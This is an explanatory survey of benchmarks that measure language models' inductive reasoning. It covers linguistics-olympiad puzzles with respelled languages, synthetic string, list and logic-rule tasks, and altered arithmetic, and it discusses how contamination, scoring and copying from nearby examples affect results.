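Before changing the spelling, researchers tried to measure how much models already knew. Bean, Hellsten and colleagues (2024), in *LINGOLY*, assembled 1,133 questions from UK olympiad puzzles in more than 90 languages. They asked each question with and without the puzzle's example sentences, using the score without them as a no-context baseline. On the harder problems, the best of 11 models scored 38.7%, 24.7 points above its baseline, so it got about 14% right without any examples to infer the rules from.

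The baseline detects prior knowledge only when that knowledge is enough to answer without the examples. A model that already knew *-sa* marked the past, but knew none of the words, would score zero without the six sentences above, yet would have one less rule to infer when given them.

Researchers can also use the baseline to filter out puzzles. For *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) started with 45 LingOly puzzles and discarded 22 after checking what GPT-4o could answer without the examples.

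Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tried a finer method in *Load-Bearing Context*, deleting a single example. Their "Question Damage Score" counts the questions that need a word found only in that example. In a puzzle on Pali, for instance, *hoti* ("is") appears in only one example, and two questions depend on it. Of 53 UK puzzles, 46 had at least one example like this. For each puzzle, the researchers made one version without its most important example and another without a random one, and told three models to answer "N/A" if they lacked enough information.

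The models rarely gave up. GPT-5.4 did so on 2 of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash on 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. Claude had answered 21 of those 30 when it had all the examples, but these 21 were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so the loss of essential words does not explain why it gave up. On a Cherokee puzzle, Gemini's score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the removal of an example it had marked as essential.

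This gives some reason to suspect prior knowledge, but each model tried each version only once, and the damage score counts only whole words. In the made-up language, sentence 5 scores zero because *nimesa* appears in neither the question nor its answer. Yet sentence 5 is the only one that shows where the past ending starts. Without it, a solver has *lurosa* for "followed" but can't tell how much of the word is the ending. The score can also overstate the damage when a solver can reconstruct a deleted word from parts that appear elsewhere.

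### Changing the spelling without breaking the puzzle

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends LingOly by giving the languages new spellings. The researchers created up to six respelled versions, which they call permutations, of each of 82 UK olympiad problems. The benchmark has 6,995 sub-questions, 1,005 in the original spelling and 5,990 in a new one. The researchers also replaced language names with "Language X" and removed cultural and geographical hints that solvers did not need.

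Each new spelling rearranges the letters of the old one. Combinations that stand for one sound, like *sh* in English, move as a unit. But a careless rearrangement can ruin a puzzle, as the Turkish suffix for "without" shows. It has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one to use:

| Form of the suffix | Vowels it follows |
|---|---|
| -sız | a, ı |
| -siz | e, i |
| -suz | o, u |
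| -süz | ö, ü |

The vowels in each row are related. Speakers pronounce o and u with the lips rounded and the tongue pulled back, and e and i with the lips unrounded and the tongue forward. The suffix always takes its vowel from the same row as the noun's vowel, so *ev* ("house") gives *evsiz* ("homeless") and *kol* ("sleeve") gives *kolsuz* ("sleeveless").

Obfuscating these words by swapping only i and u would turn them into *evsuz* and *kolsiz*. Then e would go with u and o with i, which would mislead a solver who expects similar vowels to go together. Swapping whole rows avoids this. If e changes places with o, and i with u, the words become *ovsuz* and *kelsiz*, where o still goes with u and e with i. Khouja and colleagues allow only whole-row swaps in the Turkish problem.

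They wrote a separate set of rules for every problem, and the number of possible spellings depends on what the solver has to notice. If a puzzle relies on the pairs p–b, t–d and k–g, the letters in each pair have to move together, which gives 3! = 6 arrangements, including the original. If the solver only needs to know that p, t and k belong to one group and b, d and g to another, each group can be shuffled separately, which gives 3! × 3! = 36.

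Some words had to keep their spelling. In a puzzle on the language Taa, many contestants got started by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box", and respelling it would have made the puzzle much harder. Names of people, gods and sacred places also stayed the same. Two IOL medallists from outside the project checked a sample of the new versions and found that each could be solved with the same reasoning as the original.

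### What happened to the scores

LingOly-TOO grades answers by exact match and reports three scores. For a question with m sub-questions, c₀ is the number a model gets right in the original spelling, and c₁ to c₆ are the numbers it gets right in the six new spellings.

- The original score is c₀/m.
- The obfuscated score is (c₁ + c₂ + ... + c₆)/6m.
- The worst-permutation score is the smallest c divided by m.

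Each score is averaged over the questions in a problem and then over the 82 problems. If a model gets all four sub-questions right in the original and 4, 4, 3, 4, 2 and 4 right in the six new spellings, its original score is 1, its obfuscated score is 21/24, or 0.875, and its worst-permutation score is 2/4, or 0.5.

The best score fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48 on the obfuscated ones. GPT-5 scored the 0.48, but its worst-permutation score was only 0.29, which Khouja and colleagues take as evidence that the models' reasoning is brittle. Some of the drop from 0.48 to 0.29 is probably chance, though. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering a question correctly in each of six spellings would get all six right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Testing a model six times on the same spelling would show how much of the drop comes from ordinary variation between attempts.

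Models scored higher when they reasoned for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on obfuscated problems with extended thinking on and 0.30 with it off, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.31 on its high reasoning setting and 0.13 on low. GPT-5's score fell from 0.81 on the easiest level to about 0.31 on the hardest. The published figures only cover models from 2025 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

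### Knowledge or just strange spelling?

Khouja and colleagues argue that the drop shows how much models had relied on knowing the languages. Part of their evidence is the no-context baseline, in which GPT-4o answered without seeing the examples. It got only 2% of the answers right in the new spellings, but 8% in the original spelling. In the original spelling, for example, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh because it already knew Welsh.

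The drop was also largest for some widely spoken languages. Averaged over the models, scores fell by 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 0.57 on the Italian one. Khouja and colleagues used the number of speakers as a rough measure of how much text a model had seen in each language. At the two hardest levels, obfuscation lowered scores significantly more on problems in languages with more speakers.

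To find out whether models had simply memorised the answers, the researchers tested four of them on five problems from the 2025 UK olympiad before anyone had published them online. The scores still fell:

| Model | Original spelling | New spelling | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking on | 25% | 20% | 5 |
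| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 10% | 8% | 2 |

Knowledge of the languages might explain this drop, but strange spelling might also make a puzzle harder for any solver, whatever they know. Contamination does not explain it, because the models can't have remembered the answers.

Khouja and colleagues tested that possibility on people. They recruited 172 people who spoke only English, gave each of them one of six easy problems, and randomly assigned half to a respelled version. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. The participants knew almost nothing about the languages in either case, so the unfamiliar spelling itself seems to make the problems harder.

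The size of that handicap is uncertain. Only half the participants scored above the 9% or so expected from random guessing. The difference was barely significant in one test (p = 0.041) and narrowly missed significance in another (p = 0.059). Scores rose on two of the six problems. The participants with respelled problems also spent somewhat less time on them, so they may have given up sooner, which a model is less likely to do.

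Even so, the trial weakens the case for attributing the whole drop to lost knowledge. On the same six problems, reasoning models lost 5.8 points, about the same as people. People lost about a quarter of their original score, while the best score on the full benchmark fell by just under a fifth. Khouja and colleagues also write that the drop should not be attributed entirely to language exposure. But a handicap of this size can't plausibly explain a fall of 0.59 on Japanese. As a measure of induction, an obfuscated score is probably a little too low, while an original score on a well-known language can be far too high.

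Another possible handicap is specific to language models, which read text in tokens. Tokens are often chunks of several letters that frequently occur together, and a new spelling breaks up the familiar chunks. To test for this handicap, Khouja and colleagues gave Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, the same problems with a dash between every letter, and then with each letter as its own token.

| How the model received the words | Original spelling | New spelling |
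|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% |

Neither change helped with the new spellings, so the researchers conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop. This is weak evidence, because Aya scored near the minimum throughout. With dashes, the gap between the original and new spellings also almost disappeared, as one would expect if familiar chunks had been helping with the originals. A model may use those chunks to access its knowledge of a language, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

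### What makes a puzzle hard

Splitting words into meaningful parts can help, although splitting them into letters did not help Aya. Choudhary and colleagues studied 64 puzzles from LingOly and another collection, and labelled each with the grammatical features a solver had to work out. Models did worse on puzzles with more morphology, the rules for building words from smaller parts. All the models solved a puzzle in Engenni (Nigeria) that required no morphology, but none got more than one question right in a puzzle on Ayutla Mixe (Mexico) that required a lot.

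The stronger models improved when the researchers marked the boundaries between the parts of words, which would be like writing *nime-sa* in the made-up language. Marking the boundaries makes the tokens more useful, but it also reveals the ending, which the solver was supposed to find, so the improvement is not clear evidence that tokenisation was the problem.

Models also did better when a language shared more features with English, and when they translated into English instead of out of it. To translate *nimesa selu tavi* into English, a model has to recognise the ending, but to translate "The dog heard the child" it has to produce every word exactly. In a contest for small models at the 2026 IOL, the ten leading entries did better on translating from Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, than on any other task, but none of them got any answers right when translating into Komnzo.

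Choudhary and colleagues tested ten models that predate the spread of reasoning models, so the size of these effects may have changed. But part of the difficulty seems to lie in the puzzles. When the IOL's jury marked five AI systems' answers in 2026, the systems tended to do worse on the steps that fewer contestants got right (a rank correlation of 0.57).

### Hiding which translation belongs to which sentence

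All the puzzles so far show which translation goes with which sentence, a format called Rosetta Stone. In a match-up puzzle, the translations are in random order and the solver has to match each one to its sentence. In *From Rosetta to Match-Up*, Majmudar, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted 96 UK puzzles from Rosetta Stone to match-up. They added the answers to the examples, so that every sentence had a translation, and then shuffled the English side.

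Two high-school students with olympiad experience solved 16 of the puzzles in one format or the other, as did GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both. These are the averages over the eight groups into which the researchers sorted the puzzles by topic and difficulty:

| Solver | Rosetta Stone | Match-up |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert students | 92% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 49% |

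Ordinary contestants had averaged 49% on the original Rosetta Stone puzzles. Scores on the match-up puzzles varied widely around their averages, since solvers tended to get everything right or almost nothing. On the harder morphology puzzles, GPT-5's score fell from 77.5% to 2% and Gemini's from 93% to 0%, while the students averaged 50%.

Part of this comes from the format. With 12 sentences, a model can't get exactly 11 right, because one wrong pairing forces another, and random guessing gets one right on average. Majmudar and colleagues also gave zero to any model that listed its answers in alphabetical order, which models tend to do when they can't solve a problem, even if some pairs were correct. Match-up items are easy to mark and require no spelling, but their scores may show little about how close a model came to the right answer. Two students are also too few to show how much harder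 the format is for people.

### Newer models and unseen problems

Goyal and Dan built IOLBENCH from International Linguistics Olympiad problems from 2004 to 2023, with 1,198 text problems and 52 with images. GPT-5 got 61% of the short answers right, but no model scored above 30% on questions that required an explanation. In a puzzle on Guaraní verbs, Claude Opus 4 correctly found *ja-* for "we" and *karu* for "eat", but then added two future markers, one of which belongs only in negative sentences. Another problem involves finding the sound changes between two related languages. PBEBench turns this type of puzzle into string items.

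Majmudar and Filatova report 2026 models' scores on their 53 UK puzzles before any deletions. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 74.7%, GPT-5.4 43.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 39.7%, compared with 48.4% for contestants. These averages leave out puzzles that a model failed to answer, and Claude's falls to 31.3% if those count as zero. The puzzles were in their original spelling and many had been online for years, so knowledge and contamination could have raised any of the scores.

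Sánchez and colleagues avoided contamination by testing models on the 2026 IOL problems before the problems were published. Members of the olympiad's jury marked five AI systems by the same criteria as human contestants, with points for explaining the rules as well as for correct answers. The automatic score in the table combines exact match with a measure of how many letter sequences an answer shares with the key.

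| System | Automatic score | Jury score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | Not marked |
| Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | 45.2 | Not marked |
| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 33.5 | 20.3 |
| Winning entry in the small-model contest | 19.8 | 5.9 |

A gold medal required 70.0 points and a silver 58.4. Claude would have come fourth among the 255 contestants. This suggests that the best models can now infer a grammar from examples, although five problems are a small sample.

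Sánchez and colleagues also conclude that knowing about the languages did not help the models much. Removing the names and background notes lowered Claude's automatic score by 3.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 5.6, but neither drop was statistically significant. However, Zhang and colleagues found that models can often identify a language from its sentences alone, so removing the name may hide little. Respelling the 2026 problems would be a stricter test.

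### Credit for a nearly correct translation

Khouja and colleagues defend exact-match scoring for translation, which can seem harsh, with an example from Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua. The word for "iguana" is *kahma*, and "your iguana", addressed to several people, is *kahmanama*, because *-mana-* goes inside the word. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which lacks the final *-ma*.

That is two letters short of the nine in the correct answer, so a mark based on the number of wrong letters would give it 78%. But the question tested the possessive, and the model used the wrong form and put it in the wrong place. Just copying *kahma* from the puzzle would score 56%, so this kind of partial credit mostly rewards a model for repeating what it has seen.

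The IOL results support the same conclusion. The automatic scores, which gave some credit for shared letters, were 12 to 14 points higher than the jury's for the three weaker systems. Some of that gap arose because the jury also marked explanations, and many of these systems' explanations were poor.

The jury gave partial credit for finding individual rules. Grading this way requires experts to agree in advance on how many points each rule is worth, but it can reveal problems that the answers alone would not show. In the Yélî Dnye puzzle, Gemini explained several answers with the theory that words for objects came from words for colours. When asked later how the colour words were formed, it gave the correct explanation, which contradicted that theory.

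## Making items from strings, lists and altered arithmetic

Experts need a lot of time to write and mark olympiad puzzles, but a program can generate items much faster. It draws a rule at random, applies it to random inputs, and saves some of the results as demonstrations and the rest as the answer key. If models may have seen the old items in training, the author can run the program again to get new ones. The author can also make the items harder when scores approach the maximum by changing settings such as the length of the rule.

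However, most of these items are given to models without anyone reading them first. A person writing a puzzle may notice that the demonstrations allow a second answer, but a program detects this only if its author has built in a check.

### Ruling out rival rules

The list-swapping item adapted from Chen and colleagues shows how easily an item can allow a second answer. All six rules below fit its two shorter demonstrations, [5,9] → [9,5] and [3,3,4] → [4,3,3]. The table shows what each rule does to the longest demonstration, [1,2,3,4,5] → [5,2,3,4,1], and to another list the item's author could add.

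| Rule | [1,2,3,4,5] becomes | [9,4,1,6] becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the first and last elements (intended) | [5,2,3,4,1] | [6,4,1,9] |
| Reverse the list | [5,4,3,2,1] | [6,1,4,9] |
| Move the last element to the front | [5,1,2,3,4] | [6,9,4,1] |
| Sort from largest to smallest | [5,4,3,2,1] | [9,6,4,1] |
| Swap the smallest and largest numbers | [5,2,3,4,1] | [1,4,9,6] |
| Swap the ends only if the last is larger | [5,2,3,4,1] | [9,4,1,6] |

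The longest demonstration rules out reversing, moving and sorting, but it is consistent with the last two rules in the table. Swapping the smallest and largest numbers turns the new list, [7,2,6,8], into [7,8,6,2] instead of the intended [8,2,6,7], and would get no credit. Swapping the ends only if the last number is larger than the first gives the intended answer, so exact-match scoring would not reveal the mistake.

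Both rules still fit because all three original lists are in ascending order. Adding the example [9,4,1,6] → [6,4,1,9] would exclude all five rival rules. Long, randomly ordered lists usually avoid this ambiguity, but an author can also have the program test each item against a set of likely rival rules.

### String rules with a sufficient set of examples

Another solution is to choose a rule space in which a known set of examples is always enough to identify the rule. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules that replace or delete a letter depending on the letters next to it. For example, "change b to a after ba" turns bab into baa. The window, k, is the number of letters that matter, including the one that changes, so k is 3 in this example.

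The benchmark has three classes of string function, which differ in what counts as a neighbouring letter. An input strictly local function uses only the letters of the original string. Under the rule "change a to b after b", it turns baaa into bbaa, because only the first a follows a b in the original. A left output strictly local function works from left to right and uses the letters already written to the output. It turns baaa into bbbb, because each a follows a b in the output. A right output strictly local function works the same way from right to left.

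Each class has a set of examples sufficient to identify the function, called a characteristic sample. For an input strictly local function with a window of k letters, the sample contains every string of up to k letters, paired with its output. With the letters a and b and a window of 3, there are 14 such strings, plus the empty string. A known algorithm can recover the whole function from these pairs, even though a rule like "change b to a after ba" alters only one of them, bab. The prompt also gives the class, the window and the alphabet, so missing information can't explain a model's failure.

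The window length k, the alphabet size s and the number of rules n control an item's difficulty. There are sᵏ possible conditions for a rule, and an item uses n of them. With three rules, there are only 4 possible combinations of conditions when s and k are both 2, but about 2.8 million when both are 4.

Hua and colleagues found that widening the window lowered scores far more consistently than enlarging the alphabet. In their full results, two letters with a window of 4 can be compared directly with four letters with a window of 2, because both give 16 conditions. The table shows how often a model's rules reproduced every example, for input strictly local functions with three rules.

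| Model | Two letters, window of 4 | Four letters, window of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 20% | 90% |
| o1-mini | 0% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only ten functions, but the gaps are large. The number of possible rules therefore predicts difficulty poorly unless the author also considers how many letters a rule depends on.

With four letters, a window of 4 and three rules, o3-mini found 73% of the input strictly local rules, o1-mini 37% and GPT-4o 10%. Only o3-mini reproduced all the examples for any function, and it did so for one function in ten. The word "simplest" in the paper's subtitle, "LLMs Fail in the Simplest Complexity Class", describes the kind of computation, not the difficulty of the items. An item at this setting contains about 680 examples, and a model fails it by giving a single wrong rule.

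These models date from 2024 and early 2025. o3-mini came out only a few months after o1-mini and found twice as many rules, so current models may do much better. A model that can run code could also use the known algorithm. To prevent this, Hua and colleagues made one version that withholds the class and the window, and another that uses a class of functions that no known algorithm can reliably learn.

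### Rewrites that imitate sound change

The rules in an InductionBench item all apply in a single pass through the string. In *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025), rules instead apply one after another, so their order matters.

The idea for the benchmark comes from historical linguistics. The word for "snail" in the language Tusom comes from an older word, *lin*. The final n disappeared, leaving i at the end of the word, and then a second change altered every word-final i. In the opposite order, the result would have been *li*. Linguists call it feeding when one change creates the conditions for another, and bleeding when it removes them. The benchmark imitates these interactions with find-and-replace rules. For example, replacing a with bc and then bc with x turns da into dx, but the opposite order gives dbc.

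The program generates random strings of two to six letters and applies a sequence of rewrites, called a cascade. It chooses the text each rewrite replaces from the current strings, so every rewrite changes at least one of them. The model sees the strings before and after the whole cascade and has to supply the rewrites. Naik and colleagues run the model's answer and accept any cascade within a maximum length that produces the right outputs.

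The easier version, PBEBench-Lite, has 1,008 items, each with five pairs of strings and two to five rewrites. GPT-5 solved 72.4% of them, and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, solved 62.5%. Some models did much better with reasoning, such as Qwen3-32B, which solved 41.9% with it and 1.8% without it.

The full version has 50 pairs per item and longer cascades:

| Rewrites in the cascade | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b |
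|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 84% |
| 15 | – | about 50% |
| 20 | 44% | 5% |
| 25 | 14% | – |
| 30 | 5% | – |

GPT-5 had one attempt at the items with ten rewrites and four at the longer ones, while gpt-oss-120b always had 32. Changing the cascade length clearly changes the difficulty, but the scores also depend on how much a model may write. GPT-5 did better on items with ten rewrites than on those with two to five in Lite, where its limit was 8,192 tokens instead of 65,536. The ten-rewrite items also had more pairs and a larger alphabet, which may have helped.

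Wizwand's *PBEBench* page, which collects benchmark results, lists best scores of 93.9% on Lite and 85.8% on a version labelled "Hard". If these are comparable with the original results, models have little room left to improve on Lite.

Naik and colleagues argue that the items are hard because the rewrites interact. They found that GPT-5 was less likely to solve Lite items that had longer cascades, feeding or bleeding. But when they gave GPT-5 the correct rewrites in the wrong order, it found a working order 99.7% of the time. So with up to five rewrites, GPT-5 mainly struggled to find the rewrites.

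### Do the scores predict anything real?

Naik and colleagues also tested whether PBEBench-Lite predicts how well models work out real sound changes. They gave 11 models with downloadable weights 21 items based on six pairs of ancestral and descendant languages. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 33% in up to 32 attempts. The researchers then compared the models' ranking on these items with their rankings on three benchmarks:

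| Benchmark | What the model does | Rank correlation with real sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| PBEBench-Lite | Finds a cascade of rewrites | 0.83 |
| SLR-Bench | Writes a logical rule as a program | 0.81 |
| CLUTRR | Works out family relationships from a story | 0.64 |

PBEBench-Lite comes first, but its lead over SLR-Bench is too small to mean much, since slight changes in the ranking of the 11 models could reverse it. The real items also separated the models poorly. Three models solved none and four solved one item each (5%), so their order depended on a tie-breaker that gives credit for partly correct strings. PBEBench-Lite also had the advantage of using the same prompts as the real items. The results suggest that a test with made-up strings can predict performance on a real scientific task, but not that PBEBench does this better than other induction tests in general.

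### Arithmetic with altered rules

A model can't rely on what it already knows about random strings. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) instead changes rules that every model knows. Its program takes simple calculations from a popular set of school maths problems and applies one of nine alterations. The plus sign might mean multiplication, for instance, or every result might be 5 too high, so that 123 + 10 = 138. Ordinary arithmetic still gives the right answer to about 20% of the questions, because an alteration sometimes leaves the result unchanged, as when 2 + 2 becomes 2 × 2.

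To test induction, the researchers gave models up to 512 examples of the altered arithmetic without stating the rule. To test deduction, they asked the same questions but stated the rule.

| Model | Rule, no examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 73.7% | 83.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.3% |

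Most models did much better with the rule than with 512 examples, but GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples. Perhaps the examples clarified details that a short description left vague, such as how to rotate the digits of a number.

With few examples, an answer that doesn't match the key may still follow a valid rule. To check, O'Brien and colleagues built a verifier. It sends the model's explanation, without the question or the examples, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which turns it into a Python function. The verifier runs this function on the examples and the question, and counts the answer as correct if the function reproduces every example and the model's own answer. With one example, the verifier raised GPT-5's score by 59 percentage points. With 16 or more, it made almost no difference, so for these alterations 16 examples are usually enough to keep the answer key from rejecting valid answers.

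The verifier also helps to show whether a model failed to find the rule or failed to apply it. For each wrong answer, the researchers checked whether the model had applied its own stated rule correctly and whether that rule was the intended one. With eight examples, GPT-5 had applied its stated rule correctly in 98% of its wrong answers, but that rule was the intended one in only 20%. With 512 examples, the figures were 99% and 0%.

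This suggests that GPT-5 rarely made mistakes when applying its rules, but the method may overstate how well it did so. Some of its explanations contained no clear rule, and in those cases the researchers' audit counted a translation as faithful if it reproduced GPT-5's answer.

The evidence is cleaner on questions where Qwen2.5 72B was given 512 examples both with and without the rule. When the rule was to reverse the digits of each number, the model scored 85.3% with the rule and 24.9% without it, so its main problem was finding the rule. It scored only 43.6% even with the rule when results had to be written in another number base, so applying that rule was hard in itself.

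### Do models ignore strange examples?

A model might also fail because it dismisses examples like 123 + 10 = 138 as errors. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by making a version of the task in which every example followed a different rule, so the examples were noise. If models also treated the consistent examples as noise, they should behave the same in both versions. But with 64 examples, Qwen2.5 14B fell back on ordinary arithmetic in 44.5% of answers when the examples were inconsistent, compared with 14.5% when they followed one rule.

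This is good evidence that Qwen2.5 14B does not simply dismiss consistent examples, although the researchers report the comparison only for that model.

In another test, the researchers replaced the operators with letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 96.4%, compared with 28.8% when the familiar signs had swapped meanings. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from overriding what a sign normally means. An author who wants to measure only induction should use neutral symbols and keep altered arithmetic for testing whether a model can set aside what it knows.

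Researchers can alter scientific rules in the same way. In *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) randomly changed which amino acid each three-letter DNA code stands for, so that a model could not use the real genetic code. Of the three main models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 43.8% across the whole benchmark, which also includes ordinary chemistry tasks, such as naming molecules, where prior knowledge helps.

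### How many demonstrations help

GPT-5's score on MatheMagic kept rising up to 512 examples, though most of the gain came from the first 32. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of more examples across a wider range of rules. They took 693 functions from beginners' programming problems and had GPT-4o write programs to generate inputs, including numbers, strings and lists. Running each function on its inputs gave up to 20,000 examples and ten test questions per function, or 6,930 questions in total.

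Fifteen models from 2024 received between 4 and 2,048 examples. o1-mini did best but scored below 70%, and most models scored below 40%. For most models, including o1-mini, scores stopped improving by 256 examples, well before the prompt became too long for them.

To find out why, Yan and colleagues compared new examples with repeats of the same 16. New examples gave better results, so the models were using the extra information, but the advantage shrank beyond 512 examples. They conclude that large numbers of examples distract the models. They also found that, with 64 examples, accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight was wrong.

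More examples can lower scores. In InductionBench, models reproduced the examples less often when Hua and colleagues added new strings to the sufficient set, and almost never when the set was four or five times its original size. Repeating the original strings lowered scores much less, so prompt length was not the main cause.

PBEBench offers a possible explanation. gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse when Naik and colleagues gave it 50 pairs of strings instead of 5. Each rewrite changed 31% of the strings in the small sets but only 14% in the large ones, so the model had to search through more irrelevant material. An author should add demonstrations until they rule out the likely alternative rules, and choose ones in which the intended rule has a visible effect. Further demonstrations mainly test how well a model handles a long prompt.

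### Rules written in logic

Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, automated the search for rival rules. Each item contains several small "worlds", typically with 5 to 12 objects. The objects may have either of two properties, P and Q, and two relations, R and S, connect them. Labels mark some of the objects, and the model has to write one logical formula that picks out exactly these objects in every world. One possible rule is:

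∀y (R(x,y) → ∃z (S(y,z) ∧ P(z)))

If R means "teaches", S means "helps" and P means "is tall", this picks out everyone whose pupils all help somebody tall. A common mistake is to replace "all" with "some", for example by picking out everyone who teaches somebody tall.

For the basic task, the program keeps a pool of about 1,500 rival formulas and adds a world only if it rules out at least one rival that has fitted so far. It also rejects an item if part of the intended formula, or a formula without "all" or "some", would solve it. A second task adds worlds with misleading labels that the formula must not match exactly. A third hides some of the facts and counts a formula as correct if at least one way of filling the gaps makes it work.

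| Model | Basic task | Misleading worlds | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 78.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 82.5% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 79.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 78.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 79.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The basic task separates these models better than the task with misleading worlds, where the first five are within five points of each other. A conventional solver program scored 65.9% on the basic task, higher than any of the models. Scores fall steeply at higher difficulty settings, with GPT-5.4 solving 39% of the medium items, 25% of the hard ones and 8% of the hardest.

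A formula can fit every world in an item without being the intended rule, so Batzoglou tested each correct answer to the basic task on five new worlds. When GPT-5.4's formula was no more than one symbol longer than the intended one, it was right in 92.6% of the new worlds. Longer formulas were right in 24.8%, since many combined separate cases that happened to fit the original worlds.

The same check casts doubt on the high scores in the task with misleading worlds. GPT-5.4 solved 79% of those items, but its short formulas matched only 12.1% of the new worlds they should have matched, and its longer formulas matched only 1.9%.

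## Checking whether the model found the rule or only the answer

Batzoglou could test GPT-5.4's rules on new worlds because the model had to write them down as formulas. Most induction tests require only the answer to a new case, which a model can get right without finding the intended rule.

### Three routes to one answer

The item below uses a rule from *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of list transformations:

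- [3,3,7] becomes [10,10,7]
- [2,5,8] becomes [13,13,8]
- [1,6,4] becomes [10,10,4]

The new list is [3,4,7]. The intended rule replaces the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third, which gives [11,11,7]. But no demonstration starts with its largest or middle number, so a shortcut rule, "use the sum of the two largest numbers", fits just as well. A model could also find the most similar demonstration, [3,3,7], notice that the new list is higher by 1, and add 1 to the first two numbers of that demonstration's answer. All three methods give [11,11,7], but they disagree about [9,4,7]:

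| Method | [3,4,7] becomes | [9,4,7] becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add the second and third numbers (intended) | [11,11,7] | [11,11,7] |
| Add the two largest numbers | [11,11,7] | [16,16,7] |
| Adjust the answer to [3,3,7] | [11,11,7] | [17,17,7] |

A benchmark author can check whether a model found the rule by testing it on new cases where other plausible rules give different answers. This only rules out the alternatives the author has thought of, and a model that found the right rule can still fail by making a mistake in addition.

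Another check is to ask the model to state its rule, then have a judge read the rule or a program run it. But the model may have reached its answer some other way, and it may be able to apply a rule that it can't put into words.

The author can also let the model propose lists and tell it whether each one fits the rule. This shows whether the model tries lists that could disprove its guess, but the score then depends on both induction and how well the model chooses lists and decides when to stop.

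### Leaning on the nearest demonstration

Li and colleagues compared the rules that models stated with the answers they gave. They showed each model five demonstrations and asked for the rule in one test and the answer to a new case in another. These are the results for lists of three numbers:

| Model | Correct rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 44% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% |
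| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 26% |

The gap also appeared in most of the other formats, including code and stories about trading. Li and colleagues conclude that the models often answered correctly without finding the rule.

Stating a rule may be harder than using one. To exclude this possibility, the researchers changed one demonstration so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both tasks, which shows that it was not guessing but doesn't show that the tasks are equally hard. In another experiment, giving GPT-4o five worked examples raised its score for stating list rules from 46% to 63%, while its score for answers stayed at 76%. Some of the gap therefore came from how the researchers asked for the rule.

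They also varied how close the demonstrations were to the new case, measuring distance by the largest difference between numbers in the same position, so [3,3,7] and [3,4,7] are 1 apart. With lists of five numbers, GPT-4o answered 66% of the items correctly when the demonstrations were random and 84% when they were all within 1 of the new case. When every number in every demonstration was more than 1 away, it scored 49%.

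GPT-4o's accuracy fell steadily as the new cases moved further from the demonstrations. A model that had found the rule could use it at any distance, so this is good evidence that GPT-4o relied on nearby examples. Demonstrations close to the new case might also make the rule easier to see, since they are close to one another. GPT-4o still got about half the answers right without any nearby examples, so copying can't explain all of its success.

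Li and colleagues tested no reasoning models. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that separates copying from rule use more directly. The prompt defines endings for made-up words: *-il* for "small", *-or* for "big", *-um* for "one" and *-nak* for "many". It includes examples of "small one", "small many" and "big one", the last being *zud-or-um*. The model then has to form "big many" with the word *wug*. Following the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, but copying the endings of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*.

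Of 17 open models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three showed no strong preference. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B preferred the copied answer and Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh the size, did not. Training mattered more. SmolLM2-1.7B stopped preferring the copied answer soon after Yang and colleagues replaced 3% of its training text with documents that define endings and then use them.

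So language models don't always rely on the nearest example. However, the prompt includes the meaning of each ending, so the model only has to combine given rules. The task therefore tests deduction and doesn't show how often the same models would infer those meanings from examples.

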